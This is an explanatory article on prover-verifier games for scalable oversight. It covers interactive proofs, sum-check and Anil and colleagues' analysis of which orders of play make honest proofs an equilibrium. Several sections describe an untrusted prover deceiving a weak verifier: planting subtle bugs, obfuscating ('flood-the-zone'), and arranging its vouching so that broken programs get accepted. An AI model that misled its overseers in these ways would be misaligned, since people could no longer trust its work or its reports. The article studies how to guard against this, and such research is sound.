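# Prover-Verifier Games: Whether a Limited, Trusted Verifier Can Learn to Rely on a Stronger, Untrusted Prover

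## What problem do prover-verifier games address?

A prover-verifier game trains two AI systems together so that the weaker one can use the stronger one's abilities without trusting it. The weaker system, the verifier, decides whether a claim is true and scores well when it decides correctly. The stronger system, the prover, argues for the claim and scores well when the verifier accepts it, whether or not it is true. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They took the idea from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, where researchers have examined exchanges between a powerful prover and a limited verifier since the 1980s.

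### A program and its checker

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives an example of why this would be useful. A strong AI system writes a program to meet a request in ordinary English. The request states some requirements and leaves others to a competent programmer's background knowledge. A weaker AI system, which could not have written the program, has to decide whether it does what the request asks. A person could also play this role. If someone could translate the request into a formal specification, a statement in logic of exactly which outputs are right, existing software tools could try to prove that the program meets it. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that this translation is impractical or impossible, which seems fair for many programming requests.

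The mistakes can be tiny. Hammond and Adam-Day took human-written Python solutions to coding challenges and had a language model plant a subtle bug in a copy of each. They kept an altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one of the challenge's test cases. The median bug took seven single-character edits. In one of their examples, the original program resets a counter to 1 when it reaches 4, while the altered program resets it at 5, a difference that a quick reader would miss.

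Checking that a program does what was requested is different from checking that a computer ran the program faithfully. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for the second kind of check, in which a client sends a computation to a remote machine and receives the output with a proof that the machine carried out that computation. These methods take the client's program as given, whereas Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier has to judge whether the program is the right one to run.

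Calling the verifier "trusted" means assuming that it follows its procedure and tries to reach the right answer. It may still get the answer wrong, and much of the theory is about how often. "Limited" means that it cannot settle the question alone. In complexity theory the limit is on running time, which may grow no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input. For a neural network the limit is its size and training, and for a person it is skill and time. "Untrusted" means that nobody assumes anything about the prover's aims, so any guarantee has to hold whatever messages it sends. Hammond and Adam-Day do assume that the prover could solve every task. The prover need not be hostile. When the program works, both the prover and the verifier gain if the prover shows that it does.

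*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) allows the prover either much more computing power than the verifier or extra information about the input. In the program example, both systems see the same request and code, so the prover's advantage is in what it can work out from them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the advantage was information. People had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, too little time to read it through, so they depended on a language model for what they had not read. With more time they could have answered well enough, and they could understand any passage they were shown as well as the model could. But a verifier that cannot follow the code gains nothing from seeing more of it, so success with an information gap is weak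 evidence that a verifier can handle a gap in computing power.

The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when aligning a model during training. The program example illustrates the difficulty under either definition. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of their output, and if the judges cannot tell a working program from one with a well-hidden bug, training will favour programs that look right. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including prover-verifier games, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols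 in production. AI systems nonetheless do a growing share of the checking inside those laboratories, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people may struggle to verify the resulting system of oversight.

### Interactive proofs

Complexity theory has a precise version of the problem. In an ordinary written proof, the prover sends a text and the verifier checks it. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) let the verifier make random choices and exchange messages with the prover, while allowing a small chance of error.

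Let X be the set of possible inputs and S the subset for which the claim is true. In the program example an input is a request together with a program, and S contains the pairs in which the program meets the request. Prover and verifier both see an input x, exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. Together they form an interactive proof for S, with error rates *c* and *s*, if two conditions hold:

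- Completeness: if x is in S, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − *c* when it talks to the honest prover.
- Soundness: if x is not in S, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − *s*, no matter which prover it talks to.

Hammond and Adam-Day also require that *c* + *s* be less than 1, which means the verifier must accept true claims more often than false ones. A verifier that ignores its input and accepts any claim with probability *q* fails this requirement. It wrongly rejects true claims with probability 1 − *q* and wrongly accepts false ones with probability *q*, and these always add up to 1.

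Even a modest difference between the two acceptance rates is enough, because repetition enlarges it. The parties run the exchange many times with fresh coin flips, and the verifier accepts if the share of favourable runs passes a cut-off between the two rates. Bun's (2023) lecture notes, *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, follow a common convention and allow an error of 1/3 on each side. A majority vote over eleven runs would reduce both errors to about 12 per cent, and further runs can make them arbitrarily small.

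Completeness requires only one prover that can convince the verifier of a true claim, but soundness must hold against every possible prover, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody has to prove that a false claim is false, since the verifier only has to remain unconvinced. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, because soundness covers every prover, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know what program it runs, and only has to trust that its own coin flips are random.

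### Showing that two graphs differ

The best-known example comes from Goldreich and colleagues. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can make its lines identical to the other's. The chain 1–2–3–4 and the chain 3–1–4–2 are isomorphic. A star, in which one point is joined to three others, also has four points and three lines but is isomorphic to neither chain.

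A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because every possible renaming must fail, and for graphs of twenty points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. There are better methods than trying them all, but as Bun notes, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, or a form of short written proof that would cover every non-isomorphic pair.

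With conversation and coins the prover can do it. Both parties have the two graphs, G₀ and G₁, and each round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, renames the points of the chosen graph at random, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with its answer as to which graph the verifier chose.
3. The verifier compares the answer with its coin, and rejects the claim if they differ.

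If the graphs are not isomorphic, the scrambled graph is isomorphic to only one of them. A prover with enough computing power can find out which, so it answers correctly every time. If the graphs are isomorphic and the prover is lying, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either. For example, the chain 3–1–4–2 could be a renaming of any other chain on four points, so the prover can't use it to tell how the coin fell. The prover can only guess, and it passes the round with probability 1/2. It passes ten rounds with fresh coins with probability 1/1024. In the notation above, *c* is 0 and *s* is 1/1024. Goldreich and colleagues send all the scrambled graphs in one message instead and get the same bound, 2 to the power −*m* for *m* graphs.

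At no point does the verifier work out how to tell the graphs apart. It makes up a question to which it already knows the answer, and it can do so cheaply because scrambling a graph is easy even when recognising the scrambled graph is hard. The verifier is behind in computing power, but it has arranged to be ahead by one bit of information, and no amount of computing lets a lying prover recover that bit. The secrecy is essential to this protocol: a prover that could see the coin would pass every round. (Bun also gives a protocol for the same problem in which the coins are public, so secrecy is not the only route.)

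Complexity theory shows that methods of this kind work for a surprisingly wide range of problems. The graph trick doesn't work for the program example, though, because it relies on the exact definition of "isomorphic", and "does what the customer meant" has no exact definition.

### Where two learners settle

If nobody can write down the verifier's procedure, one might try to have the verifier learn it in training, as the prover and verifier adjust to each other. The result then depends on where they stop adjusting. Game theorists call such a stopping point an equilibrium, and work on prover-verifier games often uses two versions of the idea.

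At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and makes its best reply. The leader therefore chooses its strategy by considering how the follower would reply to each option, rather than treating the follower's strategy as fixed.

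Suppose a program is correct. The prover can either write a careful walk-through of the code, which takes effort, or send a one-line assurance. The verifier can either study the message, which also takes effort, or ignore it and guess whether the program is correct. The table gives the verifier's payoff first and the prover's second.

| | Prover writes a walk-through | Prover sends an assurance |
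|---|---|---|
| Verifier studies the message | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Verifier ignores the message | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If neither player chooses at random, the game has two Nash equilibria. In the first, the prover writes a walk-through and the verifier studies it. In the second, the prover sends an empty assurance and the verifier ignores it. Both would be better off if they moved together from the second to the first, but neither gains by changing alone, because a verifier that studied empty assurances would waste its effort, and so would a prover that wrote walk-throughs nobody read.

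If the verifier moves first and commits to studying messages, the prover's best reply is a walk-through, and the verifier gets 2. If it commits to ignoring them, the prover sends an assurance, and the verifier gets 0. A verifier that anticipates these replies therefore commits to studying, which eliminates the bad equilibrium. The example is too easy in one respect, because the prover has nothing to hide. When the prover may be arguing for a false claim, it matters a great deal who commits first and exactly what each player loses by a wrong decision.

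These problems do not arise in the classical theory, because people design the verifier. Goldreich and colleagues wrote the three steps of the graph protocol and then proved what a lying prover could achieve against them. In the set-up that Hammond and Adam-Day study, the verifier starts with no such procedure. It must use inputs labelled with the correct answers to learn a way of questioning the prover that also works on new inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day chose this set-up because they hypothesize that ideas from interactive proofs will scale best to real machine-learning systems if the verifier can learn the protocol, but they concede that the theorems lose their strength when applied to such systems. A proof about a designed verifier covers every prover and every input, while training tests a learned verifier only against the provers and inputs it encounters. This raises the question of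 whether a learned verifier can still be sound.

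## How can a weak verifier check work it could not do?

When people design the verifier, complexity theorists can work out exactly which problems it can check. The answer depends on whether the verifier can question the prover and whether it can make random choices.

If a verifier can only read one fixed text and then decide, the problems it can check in polynomial time make up the class NP, in which every true claim has a short written proof and no false claim has one. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but a prover that has one can send it, and the verifier only has to check each line once. Proving that no such colouring exists is much harder. A graph of 100 points has about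 5 × 10⁴⁷ candidate colourings, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would rule them all out for every graph that lacks a valid one.

Asking questions doesn't help a verifier that uses no randomness, because the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand as a fixed text. Randomness also adds little if the verifier can't ask questions. Leshkowitz (2017), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, describes the resulting class as merely a randomised version of NP.

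A verifier with both interaction and randomness can check everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. An example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A computer can explore one line of play at a time, reusing the same memory, but a written winning strategy would need a reply to each of the exponentially many sequences of moves the opponent could make.

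Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that interactive proofs cover exactly this class. It is fairly easy to show that they cover no more, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all the possible conversations one by one and calculate how often the best possible prover would succeed. It is surprising that they cover so much. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, compare the verifier to a player in a game against the prover, where a verifier that moves at random does as well as a clever opponent.

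Lund and colleagues recall that theorists generally believed interactive proofs could reach little further than NP. Two results in December 1989 overturned that belief. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of course notes, Lund and colleagues had their result on 13 December and Shamir had his on 26 December. Nobody has yet proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, though hardly anyone doubts it.

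### Checking a sum of many terms

These results rely on the sum-check protocol. The verifier has a polynomial *g* in several variables and needs the sum of its values over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ values to add. The prover states the total, and the verifier checks it while evaluating *g* at only one point.

An example with two variables is enough to show how this works. We do all arithmetic in the field of 101 elements, so the only numbers are 0 to 100, and we replace every result with its remainder after division by 101. For example, 113 becomes 12. Take *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*xy* + *x* + 3. Its values are 3 at (0, 0), 3 at (0, 1), 4 at (1, 0) and 6 at (1, 1), which add up to 16.

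1. The prover claims that the total is 16. It sends the expression 4X + 6, claiming that this is *g*(X, 0) + *g*(X, 1), the sum over *y* with *x* left open.
2. The verifier sets X to 0 and to 1, gets 6 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 16. It then picks a number at random, say 5, and calculates 4 × 5 + 6 = 26. The prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) is 26.
3. The prover sends 10Y + 8, claiming that this is *g*(5, Y).
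4. The verifier sets Y to 0 and to 1, gets 8 and 18, and confirms that they add up to 26. It picks another random number, say 7, and calculates 10 × 7 + 8 = 78.
5. The verifier works out *g*(5, 7) for itself. The result is 70 + 5 + 3 = 78, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 17. It can't send 4X + 6, because 6 and 10 don't add up to 17. It has to send a different line, such as 5X + 6, whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 are 6 and 11. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, both lines give 6, so the prover's remaining claim is true. The prover can then answer honestly from there on, and the verifier will accept the false total. The chance of that is 1/101.

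If the verifier picks 5 instead, the prover's line gives 31 where the truth is 26, so the prover now needs a line in Y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 31. It might send 15Y + 8, which meets the true line 10Y + 8 only at Y = 0. If the verifier then picks 7, the prover's line gives 113, which is 12 in this field, while *g*(5, 7) is 78, so the verifier rejects the claim. Each of the verifier's two picks had a chance of at most 1/101 of landing where the false line meets the true one, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

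Babai, Fortnow and Lund give the general bound in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. If *g* has *m* variables, each raised to a power of at most *d*, and the verifier draws its random numbers from a set of size *N*, it accepts a false claim with probability at most *dm*/*N*. For 100 variables, powers up to 3 and a field of about 10³⁸ elements, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. Each round removes one variable, so a lying prover has to lie about simpler and simpler expressions until the verifier can calculate one unaided.

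The verifier must also reject any message whose degree, the highest power in it, is too high. In the example it accepts only straight lines. If it allowed powers up to 100, the prover could send a polynomial that equals 7 instead of 6 at X = 0 and agrees with 4X + 6 at the other 100 points. The values at 0 and 1 would add up to 17, and the verifier would catch the prover only if it happened to pick 0.

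The verifier has to keep each random number secret only until the prover has sent its message. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 5 could send 60X + 29. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 17 in the field, and its value at 5 is 26, the true value, so the verifier would find no error. Once the prover has sent its line, the verifier can announce its number openly, so sum-check, unlike the graph protocol, works with coins that everyone can see.

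### From sums to logic

The protocol matters because polynomials can represent logical formulas. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, sets out the translation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. The last of these equals 1 for three of the four settings of *x* and *y* and 0 for the fourth, so its values add up to 3, the number of ways to make "*x* or *y*" true. In general, adding up the polynomial's values over all settings counts the settings that make the formula true.

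The rules for colouring a graph can be written as such a formula, with variables for statements like "point 1 is red". The total is zero exactly when no valid colouring exists, and the prover can use sum-check to establish that it is zero. The field must have more elements than there are possible settings of the variables. In a field of 101 elements, for example, a formula with exactly 101 solutions would have a total of zero, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that it had no solutions.

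Shamir's theorem needs one more step, because a claim about a game has the form "for every move there is a reply such that for every move ...". If *f*(*x*) stands for the rest of the claim, "for every *x*" becomes the product *f*(0) × *f*(1), and "there is an *x*" becomes a similar product. Each product can double the degree, so after 100 moves the prover might have to send a polynomial of degree 2¹⁰⁰, which the verifier could never read. Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables.

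Lund and colleagues started with the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones rather than with logical formulas. The permanent counts, for example, the ways to pair off *N* boys with *N* girls when only some pairs are acceptable. In their protocol, the honest prover only has to answer questions about permanents, so a program that is supposed to calculate permanents can act as the prover. The checker runs the program on the matrix of interest and on other matrices that arise in the protocol, and never has to calculate a large permanent itself. It then, with high confidence, either confirms the answer or concludes that the program gives a wrong answer for some matrix.

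### Two provers, and proofs read in a few places

A verifier can check even more if it questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced this model in 1988. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the questions begin, neither can hear the verifier's exchange with the other. In *On the works of Avi Wigderson*, Barak, Kalai and colleagues (2024) recall that the inventors compared the provers to suspects trying to cover up a crime, who find it hard to keep their stories consistent.

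Babai and colleagues proved that two such provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions may be exponentially long. For example, a short program can describe a graph with 2¹⁰⁰ points by computing whether a line joins any two given points. Deciding whether the graph has a valid three-colouring is a problem in NEXP, and the colouring would be too long for anyone to write down or read.

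The verifier can still ask for the colours of particular points. A lone prover with no colouring could change a point's colour to suit each new question. To prevent this, the verifier puts all its questions to prover A, then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to prover B. Since prover B doesn't know what else the verifier asked, it can't adjust its answer to fit the rest. Prover A therefore has to answer as if both provers were reading from one fixed table. If the verifier asks 100 questions and one of prover A's answers departs from the table, the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of noticing. After 1,000 repetitions, the chance of missing such a departure every time is below 1 in 20,000.

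Even if the provers are held to a fixed table, a false colouring might go wrong at only one of an astronomical number of lines, and spot checks would miss it. The provers must therefore extend the table into a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, as the two lines in the example did, so a lie about the table shows up at most places the verifier might check. Babai and colleagues devoted much of their work to a test that uses spot checks to establish that the table is close to such a polynomial. Their result concerns NEXP, which theorists have proved contains problems outside NP, whereas no one has proved this of PSPACE. The protocol assumes that the provers are kept separate but does not enforce it.

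If the verifier needs only a fixed table of answers, the prover could write the table down and leave. Barak and colleagues trace how this idea led to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which Arora and colleagues proved in 1992. For any problem in NP, a prover that has an ordinary proof can rewrite it as a text that is only polynomially longer and that the verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits at random places, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts an honestly written text for a true claim, and it rejects any text for a false claim with at least some fixed probability, which repeating the check increases.

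Woodcock and colleagues borrow an illustration from *Quanta* magazine, in which a million people dine together and one of them wants to check the bill. If one line of an ordinary bill is wrong, reading 20 lines at random has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. The new format spreads the effect of any mistake so widely that a few random readings are likely to reveal it. The prover must fix the text before the verifier chooses where to look, because a prover that knew the positions in advance could invent bits that pass the check. Practical systems use cryptography to hold the prover to its text, so their guarantee covers only provers without the computing power to break the cryptography.

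### When the prover's time is limited too

In sum-check, the honest prover has to add up exponentially many terms. Shamir's theorem allows this because it places no limit on the prover's computing power. As far as anyone knows, no real machine, including a trained neural network, could compute such sums for large inputs. The theorem establishes which claims a weak verifier could check if a strong enough prover existed.

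Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) gave a protocol that real machines could run for delegated computation, where a remote machine calculates for a client. Wang explains it for a calculation written as a circuit, which consists of layers of additions and multiplications, each layer taking its inputs from the one below. The prover states the output of the top layer, and the parties use sum-check to reduce that claim to claims about values in the next layer down.

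Each application of sum-check leaves two claims about the lower layer. Pursuing both would double the number of claims at every layer, so the parties treat the two places in the layer as points on a line, and the prover sends a polynomial that supposedly gives the layer's values all along it. The verifier picks a random point on the line, which leaves a single claim. Lund and colleagues had used the same device for permanents. At the bottom, the claim is about the circuit's inputs, which the verifier already has.

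According to Wang, the verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of layers and the length of the input, but only with the logarithm of the total number of operations. For a calculation with a billion operations in a thousand layers, the layers contribute a factor of 1,000 and the operations a factor of about 30. The verifier avoids a lot of work when many operations can run in parallel. If each step depends on the one before, the circuit has nearly as many layers as operations, and the verifier avoids little work.

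*On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) calls a proof doubly efficient when the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less, ideally little more than the time it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. Such proofs exist only for problems that the verifier could solve by itself in polynomial time, so they are useful when it doesn't have that much time. Shamir's theorem, by contrast, covers problems that the verifier probably couldn't solve in polynomial time.

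Hiding the verifier's coins can also matter more when the prover's time is limited. Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that any interactive proof with hidden coins can be turned into one with open coins, but the conversion can make the honest prover's work grow faster than any polynomial. Arnon and Rothblum show that no general conversion that treats the original protocol as a black box can avoid this for doubly efficient proofs, assuming, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

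A proof system that is doubly efficient in theory can still require a lot of computation in practice. Woodcock and colleagues surveyed the available tools in 2022 and found systems with efficient verifiers, but these seemed limited to fairly small computations, mainly because producing the proof took the prover so much work.

### What the theorems presuppose

All these results begin with an exactly stated problem. The verifier could check the total of 16 because someone had written down 2*xy* + *x* + 3, and it can check a claim about colourings because "no line joins two points of the same colour" translates exactly into a polynomial. For a request in ordinary English, the protocol could at best show, with near certainty, that the program met someone's approximate translation of the request.

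The theorems also assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. The bound of 2/101 covers only unlucky choices of random numbers. If the verifier consistently miscalculated *g* at certain points, the bound would no longer hold. Soundness would still have to hold against every prover, including one that knew about the fault and exploited it.

The verifier also needs access to the description of the computation. Wang considers sum-check when the verifier cannot evaluate *g*. The prover can then choose a different polynomial and follow the protocol faithfully for that one. The false messages in the example, 5X + 6 and 15Y + 8, are exactly what an honest prover would send for 3*xy* + *x* + 3, whose total really is 17. They pass every check except the last, the comparison with *g*(5, 7), which shows that the prover used the wrong polynomial.

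This need for a description limits the method. Suppose a computation consults a black box, which answers questions without revealing how. Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed a hypothetical black box for which some claims that no solution exists have no interactive proof, even when prover and verifier can both consult it. Lund and colleagues point out that their theorem does not contradict this, because it does not carry over to computations with arbitrary black boxes. Their verifier has to turn the whole computation into a polynomial, and it has no description of the black box to translate. The same difficulty arises for a computation that consults human judgement, since nobody can write out the judgement as a formula.

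## Which game rewards an honest proof?

Anil and colleagues propose that the verifier learn its checks by playing a game with the prover. The designer then has to find a game whose equilibria are good proof systems, and most of the obvious candidates fail.

They study the shortest possible exchange. Both players see an input *x*, the prover sends one message *m*, and the verifier states how probable it is that the claim is true. Let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let *y*′ be the label that the prover defends, which is 1 whatever the truth. Each player tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

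- Verifier's loss: *L*ᵥ = E[−log *p*ᵥ(*y* | *x*, *m*)]
- Prover's loss: *L*ₚ = E[−log *p*ᵥ(*y*′ | *x*, *m*)]

Here *p*ᵥ(*y* | *x*, *m*) is the probability the verifier gives the label *y* after seeing the input and the message, and E is the average over inputs and messages. With logarithms to base 2, a player's loss is zero if the verifier gives that player's target label a probability of 100 per cent, 1 bit at 50 per cent, and infinite at zero.

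The two loss formulas align the players' interests only when the claim is true. Suppose the verifier gives "true" a probability of 90 per cent. If the claim is true, both players lose 0.15 bits, and both would lose less if the verifier became more confident. If the claim is false, the prover still loses 0.15 bits but the verifier loses 3.32, and raising the probability would help the prover and hurt the verifier.

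If the prover defended the true label instead, the two losses would be identical and the players would always cooperate. They could then settle on a code word for "true", and the verifier would have no defence against a later prover that sent it dishonestly. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes adding noise to the evidence as a simpler substitute for an adversary. Noise can make evidence worse, but it isn't optimized to mislead the verifier, so it is an easier test than an adversary.

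Anil and colleagues want the outcome to be complete and sound with no error. A verifier and prover that achieve this can be said to have a perfect protocol.

### Eight orders of play

To define the game, the designer has to choose the players' losses, who commits to a strategy first, and when the players see the input. For a neural network, committing to a strategy means fixing its weights. A player that commits before seeing the input needs one strategy that works for every input, while a player that commits afterwards can tailor its strategy to that input.

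The players can commit at the same time, with the input appearing before or after they do, or either player can go first, with the input appearing before, between or after their moves. This gives eight orders of play, which Anil and colleagues judge as follows.

| Order | Is every perfect protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a perfect protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, input | Yes | Yes | None |
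| Verifier, input, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both together, input | Yes | No | The verifier ignores all messages |
| Prover, verifier, input | No | No | The prover says nothing informative |
| Prover, input, verifier | No | No | The verifier simply has the answer |
| Input, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier simply has the answer |
| Input, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier simply has the answer |
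| Input, both together | No | No | The verifier simply has the answer |

A toy problem from the paper's proofs, with two inputs and three messages, shows all three failures. In terms of programs, the inputs are a working program and a broken one, which are equally likely. A frank prover sends a demonstration if the program works and a failed test if it is broken, and neither can be faked. An evasive prover sends the same unsupported assurance in both cases. The verifier can accept only demonstrations, accept everything, reject everything, or choose among these rules at random.

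### A verifier that has the answer

Suppose the verifier sees the program before it commits to a rule. The rule "accept everything" has zero loss if the program works, and "reject everything" has zero loss if the program is broken. Even the weakest verifier can follow either rule without reading the message.

A verifier too weak to judge the program can still pick the right rule, because an equilibrium only requires that no other rule would have had a lower loss, and in training the label pushes the verifier towards the rule that fits. Anil and colleagues call this failure the trivial verifier. It affects every order of play in which the verifier commits to a rule after seeing the input, and what the verifier learns from one program doesn't help it with the next.

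The table's claim that a perfect protocol also need not be an equilibrium under these orders seems too strong. A verifier that checks proofs perfectly has zero loss on the program in front of it, so it can't gain by changing. The prover can't either, because the verifier already accepts the program if it works and, if it doesn't, will reject it whatever the prover sends. Either way, reaching an equilibrium in these games is no sign that the verifier can check anything.

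### A prover that commits first

Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first, then the verifier, and both see the program only afterwards. If the prover commits to being frank, the verifier accepts demonstrations, rejects everything else, and has zero loss. The prover's loss is zero on working programs but infinite on broken ones, so its average loss is infinite. If the prover commits to empty assurances, the verifier can do no better than put the chance that the program works at 50 per cent every time, and both players lose 1 bit. The prover therefore chooses empty assurances.

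Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much unreliable material that people can no longer tell what is true. It is the main idea behind their Theorem 1, which covers all the games in which the prover leads. The toy problem answers both halves of the question for this order, because it has an equilibrium but the perfect protocol is not one.

The result doesn't depend on the loss being infinite. Suppose the prover's messages were only mildly informative, raising the verifier's estimate to 80 per cent for half of the programs and lowering it to 20 per cent for the rest. The prover's loss would decrease by 0.68 bits for the first half and increase by 1.32 bits for the second, so its average loss would go from 1 bit to 1.32.

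In economics, Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* studies a sender who chooses in advance what to reveal to a rational receiver. The sender can spread out the receiver's possible beliefs after the message, but their average must equal the receiver's belief before it. Spreading them out can only hurt a sender who gains less from a rise in belief than it loses from an equal fall. The prover's logarithmic loss makes it such a sender. Alonso and Câmara state in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* that no experiment would benefit such a sender if it and the receiver start from the same belief.

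A different loss would make the prover communicate, though not honestly. Suppose that 100 out of 300 programs work, that the verifier accepts any program at least 50 per cent likely to work, and that the prover only counts acceptances. The verifier accepts no programs if the prover vouches for all of them, because its vouching then gives no information, and accepts 100 if the prover vouches only for the working ones. The prover's best plan is to vouch for all the working programs and half of the broken ones. Exactly half of the programs it vouches for then work, so the verifier accepts all 200 of them, including 100 broken ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example is a prosecutor who arranges the evidence so that a rational judge convicts more often.

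Having the prover lead can still make sense in other games. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a game with different rules and payoffs, in which the prover commits first because the paper's proof constructs the prover's opponent by playing the prover against itself. This is possible only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

### Players that commit together

If the players commit simultaneously, the relevant outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and the perfect protocol is one (Theorem 3). Neither player can do better by changing strategy, because the verifier has zero loss and the prover wins on every true claim and has no message that would win on a false one.

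The reverse does not hold. Suppose the verifier ignores all messages and always gives 50 per cent, while the prover always sends the empty assurance. The verifier gains nothing by reading identical messages, and as long as it ignores them, the prover has no reason to improve them. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem. It is the same trap as the walk-throughs that nobody reads, except that here reading and writing take no effort.

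This bad equilibrium is fragile. If the prover sent a demonstration for even one working program in a hundred, the verifier would lower its loss by accepting demonstrations, and the prover would then lower its own loss by sending one for every working program. But the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't require the prover to send those first few demonstrations.

### A verifier that commits first

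When the verifier leads, it commits to a rule before the prover moves. In the toy problem, it can commit to accepting only demonstrations. The prover's best reply is then to send a demonstration for every working program, and it has no message the verifier will accept for a broken one, so the verifier's loss is zero. Committing to ignore messages would give a loss of 1 bit, so the verifier prefers the rule that rewards honest proof.

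Theorem 2 generalises this to both orders of play in which the verifier commits first and the players see the input later. It assumes that at least one of the verifier's available rules is part of a perfect protocol.

One half of the proof shows that a perfect protocol is an equilibrium, because neither player can reduce its loss by changing strategy. The verifier's loss is already zero, the minimum. The prover's loss is also zero on a true claim, and on a false claim no message would reduce it.

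The other half of the argument shows that a flawed verifier can't be in equilibrium. If the verifier is incomplete, there is a true claim for which no message fully convinces it. If it is unsound, there is a false claim for which it at least partly accepts some message, and the prover will send that message. Either way, the verifier's loss is above zero. If it had committed to the perfect rule instead, the prover would have replied with valid proofs and the loss would have been zero. A verifier that anticipates the prover's replies would therefore have chosen the perfect rule.

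The argument does not depend on which player has more computing power. A verifier that could answer every question correctly on its own would satisfy the theorem by ignoring the prover, since that strategy is also complete and sound. The verifier needs proofs only because none of its available rules gives the right answers without the prover's help.

In this game, a verifier that commits to its strategy first has no reason to change it after hearing the message, because a perfect protocol is also a Nash equilibrium. Anil and colleagues state as a corollary that every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so in training they look for a Nash equilibrium and then test whether it is also a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

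Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, found something similar in a model of a listener who decides in advance which statements to find persuasive. The speaker always wants the listener to say yes, and the true state of the world determines which statements the speaker can make. The listener may have no perfect rule, so a best rule is one that makes mistakes least often. They proved that there is always a best rule that involves no randomness, and that every best rule is still optimal once the listener has heard the speaker's statement.

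Theorem 2 needs a rule for breaking ties if the prover has to commit before seeing the input. A perfect verifier gives a false claim a probability of zero, so the prover's loss on that claim is infinite. When the prover can't see the input first, its average loss is therefore infinite whatever it does, and it has no reason to prefer sending valid proofs of true claims to sending nothing. Likewise, it has no reason to exploit a flaw in the verifier if the verifier rejects some other false claim with certainty. Anil and colleagues' proof avoids the difficulty by comparing the prover's losses one input at a time, which is legitimate if the prover commits after seeing the input.

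The paper's analysis of gradient descent adds a smoothing term that stops the verifier from ever being certain, which also removes the tie. If half of all claims are true and the verifier assigns a claim 99 per cent probability after a valid proof and 1 per cent otherwise, a prover that sends proofs has an average loss of about 3.3 bits, while one that sends none has an average loss of about 6.6. However, the smoothing also keeps the verifier from ever being quite perfect, and the theorem concerns perfect verifiers.

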